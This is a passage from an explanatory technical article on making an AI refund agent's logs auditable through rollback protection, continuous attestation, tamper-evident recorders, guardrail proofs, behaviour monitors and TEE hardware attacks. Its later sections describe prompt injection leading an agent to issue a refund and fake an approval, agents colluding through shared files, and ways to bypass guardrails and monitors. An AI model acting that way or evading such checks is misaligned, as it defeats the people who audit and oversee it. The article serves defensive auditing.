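Nimble is much faster than a hardware counter. With records in fast memory, it handled about 50,000 requests a second, 90% of them within 3.2 milliseconds. With records in Microsoft's replicated Azure Table storage, additions typically took 30 to 40 milliseconds, though some took up to two seconds. The trusted code is about 2,300 lines long, which a customer could plausibly read. Angel and colleagues used proof-checking software to prove the safety of Nimble's core protocol.

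The provider can also replace endorsers. The old ones sign their final state and erase their keys, and the new ones start only after checking signatures from a majority of the old group. In tests with a million separate logs, the replacement interrupted the service for about seven seconds.

If a majority of endorsers restart together, they lose their hashes and nobody can produce valid receipts. Angel and colleagues regard this as a loss of service but not of safety, because the customer won't accept an old log by mistake. During recovery, however, the customer could be tricked into accepting one. The refund administrator could cause the outage, offer a snapshot with genuine receipts from entry 7,000 and claim that it is the newest available. Angel and colleagues suggest that customers keep their own snapshots and compare them with the provider's. In an audit, the customer is the company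 whose administrator wants the older log, so the auditor should keep the snapshots instead.

Chu and colleagues built Rollbaccine for companies that do not want to modify their programs. It copies those programs' disk writes to other machines. In tests, it slowed the PostgreSQL database, the Hadoop file system and two ordinary Linux file systems by 19%, except in a mail-server test that constantly forces data to disk.

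### Clients that remember

Lightweight Collective Memory (LCM), by Brandenburger and colleagues, relies on the protected service's clients, the people and programs that use it, to help detect an older copy. Each client keeps the sequence number and hash of its last operation and sends both with its next request. The program in the TEE compares them with its own record for that client and stops if they differ.

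Suppose the payment company is a client of the refund log and last used it at entry 9,400. The backup from entry 7,000 has an earlier number for the company, so the company's next request exposes the rollback. A client that last used the log at entry 6,500 would not notice the rollback, because its numbers are the same in the backup. LCM can therefore detect a rollback only if at least one client has used the log since the backup and kept its own record.

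The refund agent can't fill that role if its memory is on the same server, because the administrator can restore both from the same backup. An auditor who connects for the first time on Friday can't either.

LCM also assumes that all clients behave correctly and trust one another, which makes it poorly suited to an audit. The clients share one communication key, and an administrator creates both this key and the one that encrypts the stored state. If the refund administrator does the setup, they can keep the state encryption key and forge the state directly. To use LCM, an auditor would have to do the setup instead of the company.

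LCM adds only 45 bytes to each request and 46 to each reply. With batching, the test database kept between 72% and 98% of the speed it had in SGX without rollback protection.

*HarborMaster* (Mishra, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate auditing service to look for contradictions between machines' logs. It is meant for clusters in which many TEEs work on the same data, and it relies on effects never coming before their causes. If a second machine has recorded a reply to entry 8,000, a refund server's log that ends at 7,000 can't be the newest. Because the auditing is separate, the machines don't have to wait for one another at every write. Logging added 8% to 35% overhead in tests on SEV-SNP virtual machines. The service would have nothing to compare if the refund server exchanged no messages with other protected machines.

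### Two genuine copies running at once

The administrator may also start two copies of the approved logging program from the same sealed file, taken at entry 7,213. One copy records the unauthorised payment as entry 7,214, and the other records a harmless refund. Both copies hold the same signing key. The administrator connects the payment company to the first copy and the auditor to the second, so each sees a log that grows normally and has valid signatures. Brandenburger and colleagues call this a forking attack.

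Reading a hardware counter only at startup doesn't prevent two copies of the program from running at once, because both can start while the counter is at 7,213. The program has to check the result of every increment. The first copy raises the counter to 7,214. When the second copy increments it, the result is 7,215 instead of 7,214, so the second copy stops. If the program increments the counter only once per 100 entries, both copies could run until the end of the batch.

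| Design | What has to stay honest | If all the machines restart together | If two copies run at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPM or SGX counter | One counter and the logging program | The counter keeps its value | The second copy stops at its next increment |
| A2M and TrInc | One trusted component | The component keeps its state | Only one copy can get a statement for a given number |
| Memoir | One TPM and the protected program | The TPM keeps the summary | The second copy's history stops matching the summary |
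| ROTE | All but *f* of *f* + 2*u* + 1 machines | Returning every machine to its initial state defeats the protection | The group's counter exposes the second copy |
| Nimble | The TEEs of all endorsers, with a majority still running | The service stops until the customer accepts a snapshot | The endorsers reject a second entry at the same position |
| LCM | The TEE and all clients | The clients' saved records expose an old state | Clients of different copies have to compare records |
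| HarborMaster | The TEEs and the auditing service | A consistent rollback of everything, including the auditing service, would leave no contradiction | A conflict appears if records from both copies reach the service |

Most of these designs require the auditor to enrol the refund log's counter, component or group in advance, as with an attestation key. Nimble derives a permanent identifier for each group from the public keys of its first endorsers, and the auditor can store this identifier alongside the log's signing key.

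LCM cannot immediately expose a fork to clients who never communicate with each other, but it makes the fork hard to hide for long. Each reply includes the number of the latest operation that a majority of clients are known to have seen. If the administrator separates two of five clients from the rest, that number stops rising for those two. The administrator can't reunite the groups later, because a client from one copy would send a hash that wouldn't match the other copy's records.

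Clients can find a fork sooner by contacting one another. If the payment company and the auditor have different log heads for entry 10,000, the administrator has shown them different logs. If the payment company's copy ends at entry 9,950, the auditor can compute the head at that entry and compare it with the company's over the phone.

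## What if the host is taken over while it is running?

The methods so far work only if the approved logging program keeps doing what its developer wrote. An intruder who exploits a flaw in that program, or in the kernel beneath it, can change its behaviour without restarting anything. The program still has its signing key, its counter and its good measurements, so the auditor's checks on Friday can all pass.

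### The gap between measurement and use

If a host boots on Monday and someone exploits the running program on Thursday, Friday's quote still contains the measurements from Monday's boot. Security engineers call this a gap between the time of check and the time of use. The new instructions may exist only in memory, so even a fresh hash of the program's file would match.

A TEE has the same gap, because an enclave has to accept outside input, such as new log entries. An attacker who exploits a flaw in how the enclave handles that input can use the log's signing key from inside the enclave without changing its measurement.

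Most attestation today checks a TEE only once, usually at boot, according to *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026). The draft proposes repeating the checks for as long as the machine runs. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, wrote it with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, and released it for public review in May.

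### Before and after 14:00 on Thursday

Suppose an intruder gains control of the refund server's kernel at 14:00 on Thursday, when the log has 10,500 entries. Whether the auditor can still trust an entry depends on when the agent wrote it and where the evidence for it was when the intruder took control.

| Entry | Evidence at 14:00 | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Written before 14:00 | A copy, or a log head that covers the entry, is out of the intruder's reach | The approved software wrote it, and any later change will show |
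| Written before 14:00 | Everything is on the server, with no protection from the kernel | The intruder may have changed or deleted it |
| Written after 14:00 | Any | The intruder may have invented it, or left others out |

*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) calls log entries made after a takeover "worthless", because the attacker controls the software that generates them. An auditor might still confirm a few of them using outside records, such as the payment company's books.

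Entry 7,214 is safe if a head that covers it left the server before the takeover. But the auditor usually doesn't know when the takeover happened. If it happened at entry 7,100, the intruder's software could have written entry 7,214. An administrator who can't remove the entry might claim that it did. Dated evidence that the server was still sound on the day of the payment would make that claim much harder to sustain.

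Research on this problem mostly assumes an outside attacker. Gandhi and colleagues, for example, assume that trustworthy administrators set up and manage the machine. But the refund administrator has had full control since the first day, so the host was effectively taken over before the first log entry. The designs below help against this administrator only if the company has built a server on which administrators cannot change the kernel or the recorder.

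### What IMA catches while the server runs

IMA, the part of Linux that measures files as the system opens them, narrows the gap because it keeps working after boot. Suppose Thursday's intruder copies a log-editing tool to the server and starts it. IMA measures the tool before it runs, so the tool's hash is in PCR 10 before the intruder can interfere. Deleting the tool from IMA's list would make the verifier's replay fail, and restarting the server to clear PCR 10 would raise the TPM's reset count.

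Spina and colleagues recommend that developers of AI systems keep safety rules and system prompts (the standing instructions to a model) in separate files, so that IMA can measure each one. A changed instruction could make an agent approve refunds it should reject, even if every program on the server is the approved version.

But IMA measures files, so it misses an exploit that stays in memory. It may also miss code written in interpreted languages such as Python, which many AI systems use. IMA measures the Python interpreter when it starts, but not necessarily the scripts that the interpreter loads or generates later.

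### Repeating the attestation

If the auditor asks for a quote only on Friday, they won't learn until then about a change that IMA recorded on Thursday. Keylime, an open-source attestation system, shortens this delay by repeatedly requesting a fresh quote and the IMA list from each machine. Its verifier reports a machine as soon as it finds an unapproved hash.

The MITRE framework adds evidence about the running kernel and programs, by default every 60 seconds. Software on the machine hashes the kernel's table of system calls (the requests that programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file) and lists the loaded kernel modules. It also compares new processes and outgoing network connections with lists of expected ones. The operator can treat unexpected behaviour as an alert at first and as a failure once the lists are reliable.

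Suppose the refund server passes a check at 14:00:00, the intruder takes over at 14:00:05, and the check at 14:01:00 fails. The takeover goes undetected for 55 seconds, and the auditor knows to within a minute when it happened. An agent that writes 1,000 entries a day averages fewer than one a minute, so few new entries are in doubt.

The older entries are a bigger problem. Recomputing the hashes after entry 7,214 takes milliseconds, so the intruder can easily rewrite the log between two checks. The company can deal with this by putting the current log head in each quote, as in the method described earlier, so that every check also gives the verifier a checkpoint.

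Checking more often doesn't help with changes the check can't detect. Spina and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can use Linux's tracing features to attach code to kernel functions without altering the system-call table or the list of modules. An attacker whose actions stay within the expected behaviour also passes the check. The hash of a kernel table reflects only the table's state at the moment of the check, so an intruder who restores the table before the next check leaves no trace in the hash. PCR 10 is better in this respect because it keeps every measurement until a restart.

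An intruder might instead block the reports. The framework therefore treats it as a failure if no report arrives for twice the reporting interval, which is two minutes by default. After any restart, the machine has to pass a full set of checks before anyone trusts it again.

The framework also moves part of the verifier's work onto the machine. A program inside or next to the TEE compares the evidence with the reference values and sends out only a signed result. This keeps private data on the machine and saves bandwidth, since a kernel check can cover gigabytes of memory. But the framework allows this program to run in a container that shares a kernel with the workload, and an intruder who controls that kernel could probably falsify the result. The framework's other option is to run the program at a higher privilege level than the kernel, which avoids this weakness.

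### CUSTOS: a hash in an enclave and copies on other machines

Repeated attestation can reveal a takeover, but it doesn't preserve the log. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues) cites reports that 72% of incident response specialists have come across tampered logs. To preserve the log, the record has to be moved out of the intruder's reach before the takeover, and several research groups have built recorders that do this. They record operating-system events, such as a program opening a file, and a busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of these a second.

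CUSTOS, published in 2020, separates hashing from signing, because signing every event would be too slow:

1. The operating system produces an event. The ordinary logging software stores it and passes it to an SGX enclave.
2. The enclave adds the event to a running hash in its protected memory.
3. When an auditor sends a request, the enclave signs the hash. This closes a block of entries, and the enclave starts a new one.
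4. The auditor checks the signature against the stored entries.

If an intruder takes over the host and edits an earlier log entry, the next audit fails because the enclave's hash still covers the original. If the intruder kills the logging program before it signs, the program reports an error when it restarts. The program increments a hardware counter each time it starts and seals an up-to-date record only when it shuts down properly, so a forced stop leaves the sealed record out of date. The counter doesn't wear out because it increases only once per start.

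CUSTOS processed up to 1,086,956 events a second, compared with at most 1,266 for an earlier TEE-based logger on the same hardware. CUSTOS slowed demanding programs by 2% to 7% compared with ordinary, unprotected logging.

An intruder who doesn't mind being detected can still delete the log. CUSTOS therefore has machines audit one another. At regular intervals, each one picks others at random, checks their newest entries and keeps a copy. In a test network of 100 machines, this added 3% to network traffic.

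An attacker who controls several machines might get lucky and have only those machines receive the copies. Suppose there are *N* other machines, *f* of them are under the attacker's control, and each block goes to *r* machines. If the server handles audit requests in the order they arrive, the probability that every copy goes to a machine the attacker controls is:

(f / N) × ((f − 1) / (N − 1)) × … × ((f − r + 1) / (N − r + 1))

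If the attacker controls 50 of 100 machines, this probability is about 5.9% with four copies and about 0.06% with ten. But if the refund company's administrator runs all the machines, *f* equals *N* and the probability is 100%. The auditor would have to add machines that the company does not control.

### HardLog and OmniLog: saving entries before the attacker can act

*HARDLOG*, by Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, describes two practical drawbacks of tamper-evident logs such as CUSTOS: an ordinary crash can look like tampering, and the newest entries may exist only on the machine under attack. Some systems guarantee only that entries at least ten seconds old have been saved, while an attacker may need just a few hundred milliseconds to delete the traces of a break-in.

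HardLog (2022) sends entries to a separate device with its own storage. The prototype used a small commercial computer board connected by USB. The server can add entries but cannot change or delete them. A remote administrator can retrieve and delete entries over an authenticated connection, so in the refund case the auditor should hold the credentials for deletion.

Saving every event separately would be slow because each transfer adds a fixed delay. In one measurement over USB 3.0, a 512-byte transfer took about 90 microseconds, while sending 2,000 times as much data at once took only about 48 times as long. HardLog therefore makes the server wait only before critical events, such as starting a program or changing a user's permissions, which attackers commonly need to gain control. Such an event can proceed only once all earlier entries are on the device. Other entries reach it within 15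 milliseconds. The average slowdown was 6.3% compared with no logging.

Gandhi and colleagues argue that a 15-millisecond delay is still too long. On their test machine, a simple attack took about five milliseconds to load a module into the kernel and overwrite a chosen part of memory. This contradicts HardLog's assumption that entries for less critical events can safely be delayed.

Their own design, OmniLog, makes every event wait only until its log entry is in protected memory, which is much faster than a USB device or a network. A small monitor, which has higher privileges than the operating system, controls that memory. On x86 processors, the monitor uses the features that isolate virtual machines, and on Arm it uses a TEE called TrustZone. A second protected component later moves the entries to a drive that the operating system can't access. The monitor also intervenes when the machine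 shuts down or resets, so that entries still in memory reach the drive.

| Design | Where the protected record is | When an entry is safe | Average or range of slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSTOS | A hash in an enclave, and copies on other machines | From undetected changes once the enclave has hashed it, and from deletion once enough other machines have copies | 2% to 7% |
| HardLog | A separate device | Before the next critical event, or within 15 milliseconds | 6.3% |
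| OmniLog | Protected memory, then a protected drive | Before the event proceeds | 3.2% on Arm, 3.6% on x86 |

These percentages are not directly comparable. The CUSTOS figure is the overhead on top of ordinary logging, and OmniLog records every system call while the others record only some.

A refund agent's own log is so small that these speeds hardly matter. Its developer could treat every payment as a critical event and hold the money until its log entry is on a separate device. At 1,000 entries a day and 90 microseconds each, the agent would spend about a tenth of a second a day waiting.

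### Events that never reach the log

Protecting log entries doesn't help if important events are never logged. Gandhi and colleagues collected 164 published programs that exploit flaws in the Linux kernel and compared the system calls in each with seven sets of logging rules, taken from five security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research. The best set would have recorded, on average, only 15.4% of an attack's system calls. Five of the sets would have recorded nothing for more than 40% of the exploits, even though nobody had designed these programs to avoid logging.

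Companies leave events out because recording all of them slows programs down. Logging every system call with Linux's standard audit software added 261% overhead to one popular data-caching program. OmniLog's lower overhead makes complete recording practical, at least in tests.

A complete list of system calls might show that the agent's process sent 600 bytes to the payment company at 11:42, but encryption would hide whether this was a refund and for how much. The list can still help an auditor find omissions. If the agent's log has no payment at 11:42, the auditor can ask what the agent sent.

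A false entry is harder to find. Suppose entry 7,214 records a manager's approval that no manager gave. The enclave in CUSTOS would hash this entry, HardLog would save it and a TPM would sign a head that covers it. Someone could also cause the false approval without taking over the server, by putting an instruction in a customer's message that leads the model to issue the refund and report an approval. The approved program would still be running, with its kernel intact. Spina and colleagues place this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, outside the scope of infrastructure attestation.

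### Recording what crosses the boundary

An agent that writes its own log is reporting on itself. A recorder outside the agent can instead capture the messages that the agent has to send to get anything done. Aublin, Kelbert and colleagues, in *LibSEAL*, built such a recorder for online services. It replaces the software that handles TLS, the encryption used for most web traffic, and runs the sensitive parts in an SGX enclave:

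1. A client's encrypted request arrives, and the enclave decrypts it.
2. The enclave logs the relevant parts and passes the request to the service.
3. The service returns its response to the enclave.
4. The enclave logs the response, encrypts it and sends it to the client.

The service can't answer a client without giving the response to the recorder. If a provider switched back to ordinary TLS software to avoid the log, that software couldn't present the service's certificate, because the private key is inside the enclave, and clients who check the certificate would notice. The provider could also send fake requests to make the log look right, but clients can prevent this by signing in with their own certificates.

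With LibSEAL, a server could handle 14% fewer requests for Git, which stores versions of software, and 13% fewer for ownCloud, a document-editing service. Aublin and colleagues couldn't install LibSEAL on Dropbox's servers, so they sent Dropbox traffic through an intermediary server running it. The median time for an upload message rose from 363 to 377 milliseconds.

A refund company could place a similar intermediary between its agent and the payment company. The intermediary would hold the only credential for issuing refunds, so the agent couldn't pay anyone without the intermediary recording it. If the agent wrote a false amount in its own log, the log wouldn't match the intermediary's record. The auditor should ask the payment company which credentials exist for the account, because an administrator with another credential could issue refunds without using the intermediary.

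LibSEAL can also check its log against rules that developers write as short database queries. For refunds, a rule might require every payment to have an approval from a manager's own account. That rule would expose the false approval in entry 7,214, as long as managers also send their approvals through the recorder.

A boundary record contains what the agent sent and received, but not its reasons. If the agent rejects a legitimate claim without contacting anyone, the record may not show the rejection at all. An auditor therefore still needs the agent's own log, and can give it more weight where the two records agree.

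LibSEAL would need changes before an auditor could rely on it against a dishonest operator. Aublin and colleagues assume a provider that makes mistakes and wants to hide them but is not actively malicious, and they expect that provider to run the machines that keep the log's rollback counter. LibSEAL deletes entries it no longer needs and recomputes the hashes of the rest, which saves space but removes history that an auditor may want. It also puts a lot of code in the enclave. The whole system has about 345,000 lines, most of them from an existing TLS library, while CUSTOS has 658 lines in its enclave. More code usually means more flaws for an attacker to exploit after a good measurement.

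### Proof that a guardrail ran

Another approach is to have attested software check the agent's actions as they happen. A guardrail is a program that examines an agent's inputs, tool calls or answers and blocks those that break its rules. Customers usually have to take a company's word that it uses one. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes evidence that customers can check themselves.

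The developer puts a public guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads both into a TEE, which measures them. The wrapper then loads the developer's private agent, which the TEE does not measure. All messages to and from the agent pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the TEE signs the wrapper's measurement together with a hash of the user's request and the answer. The user can compare the measurement with one computed from the public code, without seeing the agent.

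Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the signed evidence in 100 and the answer in another 100. Verification correctly failed every time. Generating answers and running guardrails took 25% to 38% longer than without a TEE. Producing the evidence added about 100 milliseconds, and checking it took about five.

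The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour, at $0.192 instead of $0.0104, mainly because a Nitro enclave keeps its entire system in memory. The comparison is with a very small server, so a company that already rents a larger one would see a smaller increase.

The evidence shows that the guardrail ran, not that it made the right decision. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails tested, identified only 54% of the unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and look for answers that get past it. If a flaw in the wrapper lets the unmeasured agent run commands inside the TEE, the agent could bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting what the developer loads later to text instructions that cannot run as code, and they warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety.

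For the refund log, this could provide good evidence that a particular guardrail examined a payment request before the agent sent it. But as with TRACE, the administrator could leave out the record for entry 7,214 without affecting the rest.

### Attesting behaviour instead of code

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) consider an agent whose software and credentials are genuine but whose instructions come from an attacker. Measuring the agent's code wouldn't reveal the problem, so their system, AEGIS, attests what the agent does. They designed it for scientific computing clusters, where many users share machines and storage.

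Each agent gets a profile that lists the files it may open, the network addresses it may contact, the tools it may run and how much data it may send. A monitor in the Linux kernel watches the agent's system calls. Every second, software on the machine signs a summary and sends it to a central verifier. If the agent has gone outside its profile, the verifier can slow it down, suspend it or end its session. The verifier also compares agents with one another, because two of them might pass data through a shared file while each appears to behave normally.

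Li and colleagues ran four kinds of attack three times each, and AEGIS detected all twelve. The median detection delay was about half a second, because the attacks began halfway through the one-second interval between checks. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds. The agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before AEGIS detected the attacks, which is little data but enough for a password. In a separate test with 42 legitimate actions, AEGIS raised no false alarms.

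These tests were small, and the researchers wrote the attacks themselves. In a controlled version, AEGIS missed one of the four attacks when they turned off an optional list of known malicious instructions, so the permitted-behaviour rules alone did not catch every attack.

AEGIS also trusts the kernel and the software that collects the evidence, so an intruder who took over the refund server's kernel could send the verifier false summaries. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and also say the guarantee is only as strong as the profile. A refund agent's profile has to let the agent send requests to the payment company. AEGIS can read the address and the number of bytes but not the encrypted contents, so an unauthorised refund of $900 could look the same as an authorised one.

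## What must the verifier trust, and how has that trust failed?

Attestation moves an auditor's trust from the refund administrator to the company that made the processor, the people who wrote and compiled the logging program, and whoever runs the verifier. The purpose is to avoid relying on an administrator who may gain a lot from hiding a $900 refund. Intel gains nothing from hiding it, although outsiders can barely inspect the security hardware that Intel and AMD make.

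The reply holds only if the trust really leaves the suspect's hands, and a company that runs an agent often owns or rents the server that holds the log. Friday's evidence depends on these assumptions:

| What the auditor assumes | What the administrator could do if it is false |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer's keys are secret and its certificates are honest | Present evidence with no genuine hardware behind it |
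| The processor's firmware has no exploitable flaw | Falsify the measurements or steal the signing key |
| The logging program has no exploitable bug | Make the approved program sign a log without entry 7,214 |
| The reference values come from the source code that someone reviewed | Run a program that skips certain payments and still get a match |
| The verifier is independent of the company | Get a favourable result whatever the evidence |
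| Whoever runs a virtual TPM is honest | Obtain a quote with any register values, with that party's help |
| Nobody hostile can open the machine | Extract keys and sign any evidence at all |

### The manufacturer's keys

Intel and AMD each have root keys at the top of their chips' certificate chains. Anyone who obtained such a key could certify a key pair made on a laptop, and verifiers would accept the laptop as a genuine TEE. Pinning the refund server's key at enrolment helps, because the laptop's key would be different. But according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026), the manufacturer knows each chip's attestation key or the secret behind it. A dishonest manufacturer could therefore sign with the pinned key, and the auditor cannot rule this out.

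On current TEEs, every security update also changes the attestation key, so a pinned key may stop matching after an honest update. Sakurai proposes recording the processor's permanent identifier instead, which appears in the evidence or in the manufacturer's certificates.

### Firmware flaws and AMD's Milan processors

In SEV-SNP, a small security processor inside the main chip runs its own firmware and signs the evidence. AMD expected flaws in this firmware, so each version gets a different signing key. Leaving out some detail, the keys come from a secret root seed, which serves as the value for version 255, and each lower version gets the hash of the one above:

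Kᵥ₋₁ = H(Kᵥ)

Version 11 can compute version 10's value, but version 10 would have to reverse the hash function to compute version 11's. If attackers break version 10, AMD releases version 11 and verifiers stop accepting version 10.

The scheme fails if anyone gets the root seed. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP, using software alone. They needed control of the host and its firmware storage, which the administrator of a company-owned server would normally have. With the seed, they could forge evidence for any firmware version. Checking for a minimum version therefore gives no protection on Milan, since the forger can claim the newest one.

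Shen and Qin reported the first part of their attack to AMD in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD replied that the second part needed no action because it depends on the first, which exploits a flaw AMD disclosed in 2021. The second part does depend on the first, but the 2021 flaw is in code that AMD built permanently into the chip and cannot replace. AMD issues separate certificates for each processor generation, so a cautious verifier can refuse all Milan processors. Shen and Qin did not show the same result on later generations.

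Manufacturers can fix many other flaws. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found one in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the processor's low-level instructions. The flaw allowed malicious microcode to run under SEV-SNP. Shen and Qin also describe CacheWarp, which let a host roll back part of a running virtual machine's state. If that part included the log head, the logging program could return to an older log without anyone changing the disk. AMD released updates for both flaws, so a verifier that requires a recent version is protected from them unless the machine has a Milan processor.

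### A bug in the approved program

The auditor may not hear for months about a bug that lets someone misuse the logging program's signing key. Suppose an auditor checks a log in October, and in December the developer announces that a malformed refund record could make the program replace its stored log head. The October evidence correctly identified the program, but the log is now in doubt because that version had the bug. Auditors should keep the program's measurement with each result so that they can find earlier audits that relied on a faulty version.

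### Reproducible builds

The hardware measures the compiled program, not the source code that a reviewer reads. The refund company could show the reviewer source code that logs every payment but compile its logger from another version that skips certain ones. If the company also supplies the reference value, the verifier will find that the measurement matches it.

Reproducible builds solve this problem by ensuring that the same source code, with the same tools and settings, always produces exactly the same file. Ordinary builds often don't, because they insert details such as the date or a folder name. Once the developer removes these differences, the auditor can compile the reviewed code and compute the reference value without the company's help.

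For an isolated virtual machine, the auditor has to reproduce everything in the measured starting contents, including the virtual firmware. The primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) lists an open-source tool, sev-snp-measure, that computes the expected measurement.

A tampered compiler could still add the same hidden instructions to everyone's copy, so it helps if several people compile the code with tools they obtained separately.

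Some companies won't let outsiders read their code. For these cases, *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a builder and an auditing program that run in TEEs and certify the result without revealing the code. The reference value then also depends on a TEE. A developer who hosted that TEE and extracted its keys could forge the certificate, so the paper recommends that a neutral third party provide the machine.

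### Who runs the verifier?

Intel allows third parties to verify SGX evidence with their own services, including ones they run on their own premises. The auditor can set up an independent verifier, but the refund company can also set up one that approves its own evidence. A report that the server "passed Intel attestation" therefore doesn't show who checked the evidence.

Some systems use a central server that checks the hardware evidence and issues an identity document, which other parties accept without repeating the check. Sakurai contrasts this with designs in which each party checks the evidence itself. A central server is convenient inside one company, but an outside auditor who accepts its document is trusting the company.

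### Virtual TPMs

A virtual TPM is a program on the host that emulates a TPM for a virtual machine. The host's operator, usually a cloud provider, keeps and certifies the virtual TPM's keys, so it could copy them or produce a quote with any register values.

How much this matters depends on whether the suspect controls the host. If the refund company rents an ordinary virtual machine from a large cloud provider, the company's administrator controls the inside of the machine but not the provider's host, so a quote from the provider's virtual TPM is useful evidence even if the administrator is dishonest. If the company runs its own host, the administrator can probably copy the virtual TPM's keys from a file, and its quotes prove almost nothing. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor has to check who certified the endorsement key.

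Some cloud providers run the virtual TPM inside a TEE, where the host can't read its keys. The auditor then depends less on the provider and more on the processor's manufacturer.

### If the suspect can open the server

A processor can hold only a little data, so a TEE keeps most of its contents in separate memory modules, and the processor encrypts the data before sending it there. Someone who can open the server can reach the connection between the processor and the memory. Since 2024, researchers have shown four times that the encryption isn't strong enough to protect against an attacker with this access.

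BadRAM (2024) broke the assumption that a memory module reports its size correctly. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers gained access to encrypted memory, undermined SEV-SNP's attestation, and could replay old encrypted data. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* warns that an attacker who controls the operating system may be able to do this without opening the machine if the memory module does not meet the standard.

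Systems can check for false memory sizes when they start. Battering RAM (2025), by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, defeated these checks with hardware that behaves normally at startup and changes its behaviour later. The researchers could then corrupt or replay encrypted memory on a running server (The Hacker News, 2025).

The WireTap and TEE.fail attacks (both 2025) only read the encrypted data. Current server TEEs use deterministic encryption, so the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and an observer can learn secrets from the repetitions. SGX on PCs used to avoid this, but it could protect only a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that switching to deterministic encryption let Intel raise the limit from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

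| Attack | Equipment | Products affected | Did the researchers extract an attestation key? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Less than $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | No, they got around attestation without one |
| Battering RAM | Less than €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Intel says the method can reach SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap | Less than $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Yes |
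| TEE.fail | Less than $1,000 | Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Yes, for SGX and TDX |

KU Leuven is the source for the cost of Battering RAM, and SecurityWeek for the cost of WireTap. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for reading memory traffic from second-hand parts. They say earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

In both WireTap and TEE.fail, the key came from a fully updated machine. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, adds that the TEE.fail researchers forged a TDX quote with nonsensical measurements and that the quote still verified at Intel's highest trust level.

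On AMD processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted a signing key from a program inside an isolated virtual machine. They did not extract AMD's own attestation key, but for a log, losing the program's key could be just as bad. If the program is the refund logger, an attacker with its key can sign a new history, and the auditor already trusts that key.

Chuang and colleagues also bypassed attestation for NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects work on graphics processors. With a forged TDX quote, they could present another computer's NVIDIA evidence as their own and run the work unprotected.

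Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that TEE.fail requires control of the operating system's kernel as well as the hardware. An outside intruder might find that control difficult to get, but an administrator already has it. Estimates of how long the attack takes range from three minutes on Schneier on Security to about 15 in the forum post. The refund administrator has two days, though the researchers' estimates don't include the time a beginner would need to build the equipment and learn to use it.

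### "Out of scope"

In response to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel said its memory encryption does not protect against such attacks and cited its own 2021 paper on those limits. It did not plan to give either attack an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel's response to the TEE.fail attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), kept this position and listed the affected products as 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6.

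AMD catalogued BadRAM as a medium-severity vulnerability. But in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. It gave the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* for not fixing a similar attack reported by KU Leuven's researchers and others.

The manufacturers have a reasonable defence, since they published these limits before the attacks. They designed server TEEs for data centres whose operator protects the hardware. Chuang and colleagues object that many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator. An auditor who accepts TEE evidence from a server in the refund company's own office makes the mistake of relying on the company to protect the hardware.

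Intel's technical paper on its memory encryption, revised in April (Intel, 2026), lists confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial" and replay protection as "no", even in the stronger of the two encryption modes. That mode, available on newer Xeon processors, can help against attacks like Battering RAM, but it does not fix the repetitions that TEE.fail exploited.

SGX-based loggers and Nimble's endorsers keep the newest log head in protected memory and assume that nobody can restore an old value there. Without replay protection, someone with physical access might be able to restore one, which would allow rollback, although none of these researchers demonstrated this on a log.

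### What an extracted key does to the refund log

Suppose the refund company owns its server and the administrator extracts the TDX attestation key on Thursday. On Friday the auditor sends a fresh nonce. The administrator can use any computer to write a quote containing that nonce, the approved measurement and the head of a log that omits entry 7,214, then sign it with the extracted key. The verifier's procedure cannot detect the forgery, because the certificates are genuine, the firmware version is current and the quote is signed with the enrolled machine's key.

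The administrator can also backdate evidence, for example by forging a quote that appears to date from Monday and claiming to have found it in the archive. Once an auditor suspects that a key has leaked, every quote signed with it is doubtful, even the genuine ones, unless someone other than the administrator received and dated them before the leak.

### Do updates and revocation restore trust?

*SGX.fail*, an older paper on attacks against SGX, describes how Intel could recover from a compromise by issuing a microcode update and new attestation keys. This works well when the update removes the flaw that exposed the old key. It doesn't work on Milan, where the attacker can derive the new keys too. It also helps little against TEE.fail, because the new key is as easy to extract as the old one. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update can change the memory encryption,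 and as of 2026 Sakurai considers waiting for new hardware unrealistic.

Revocation means adding a key's certificate to a list of certificates that verifiers should reject. Intel did this in November 2025 after a bot connected with TEE.fail began producing forged quotes. Intel told anyone verifying SGX or TDX evidence to fetch a list issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November. A verifier with an older copy would presumably have kept accepting the bot's quotes.

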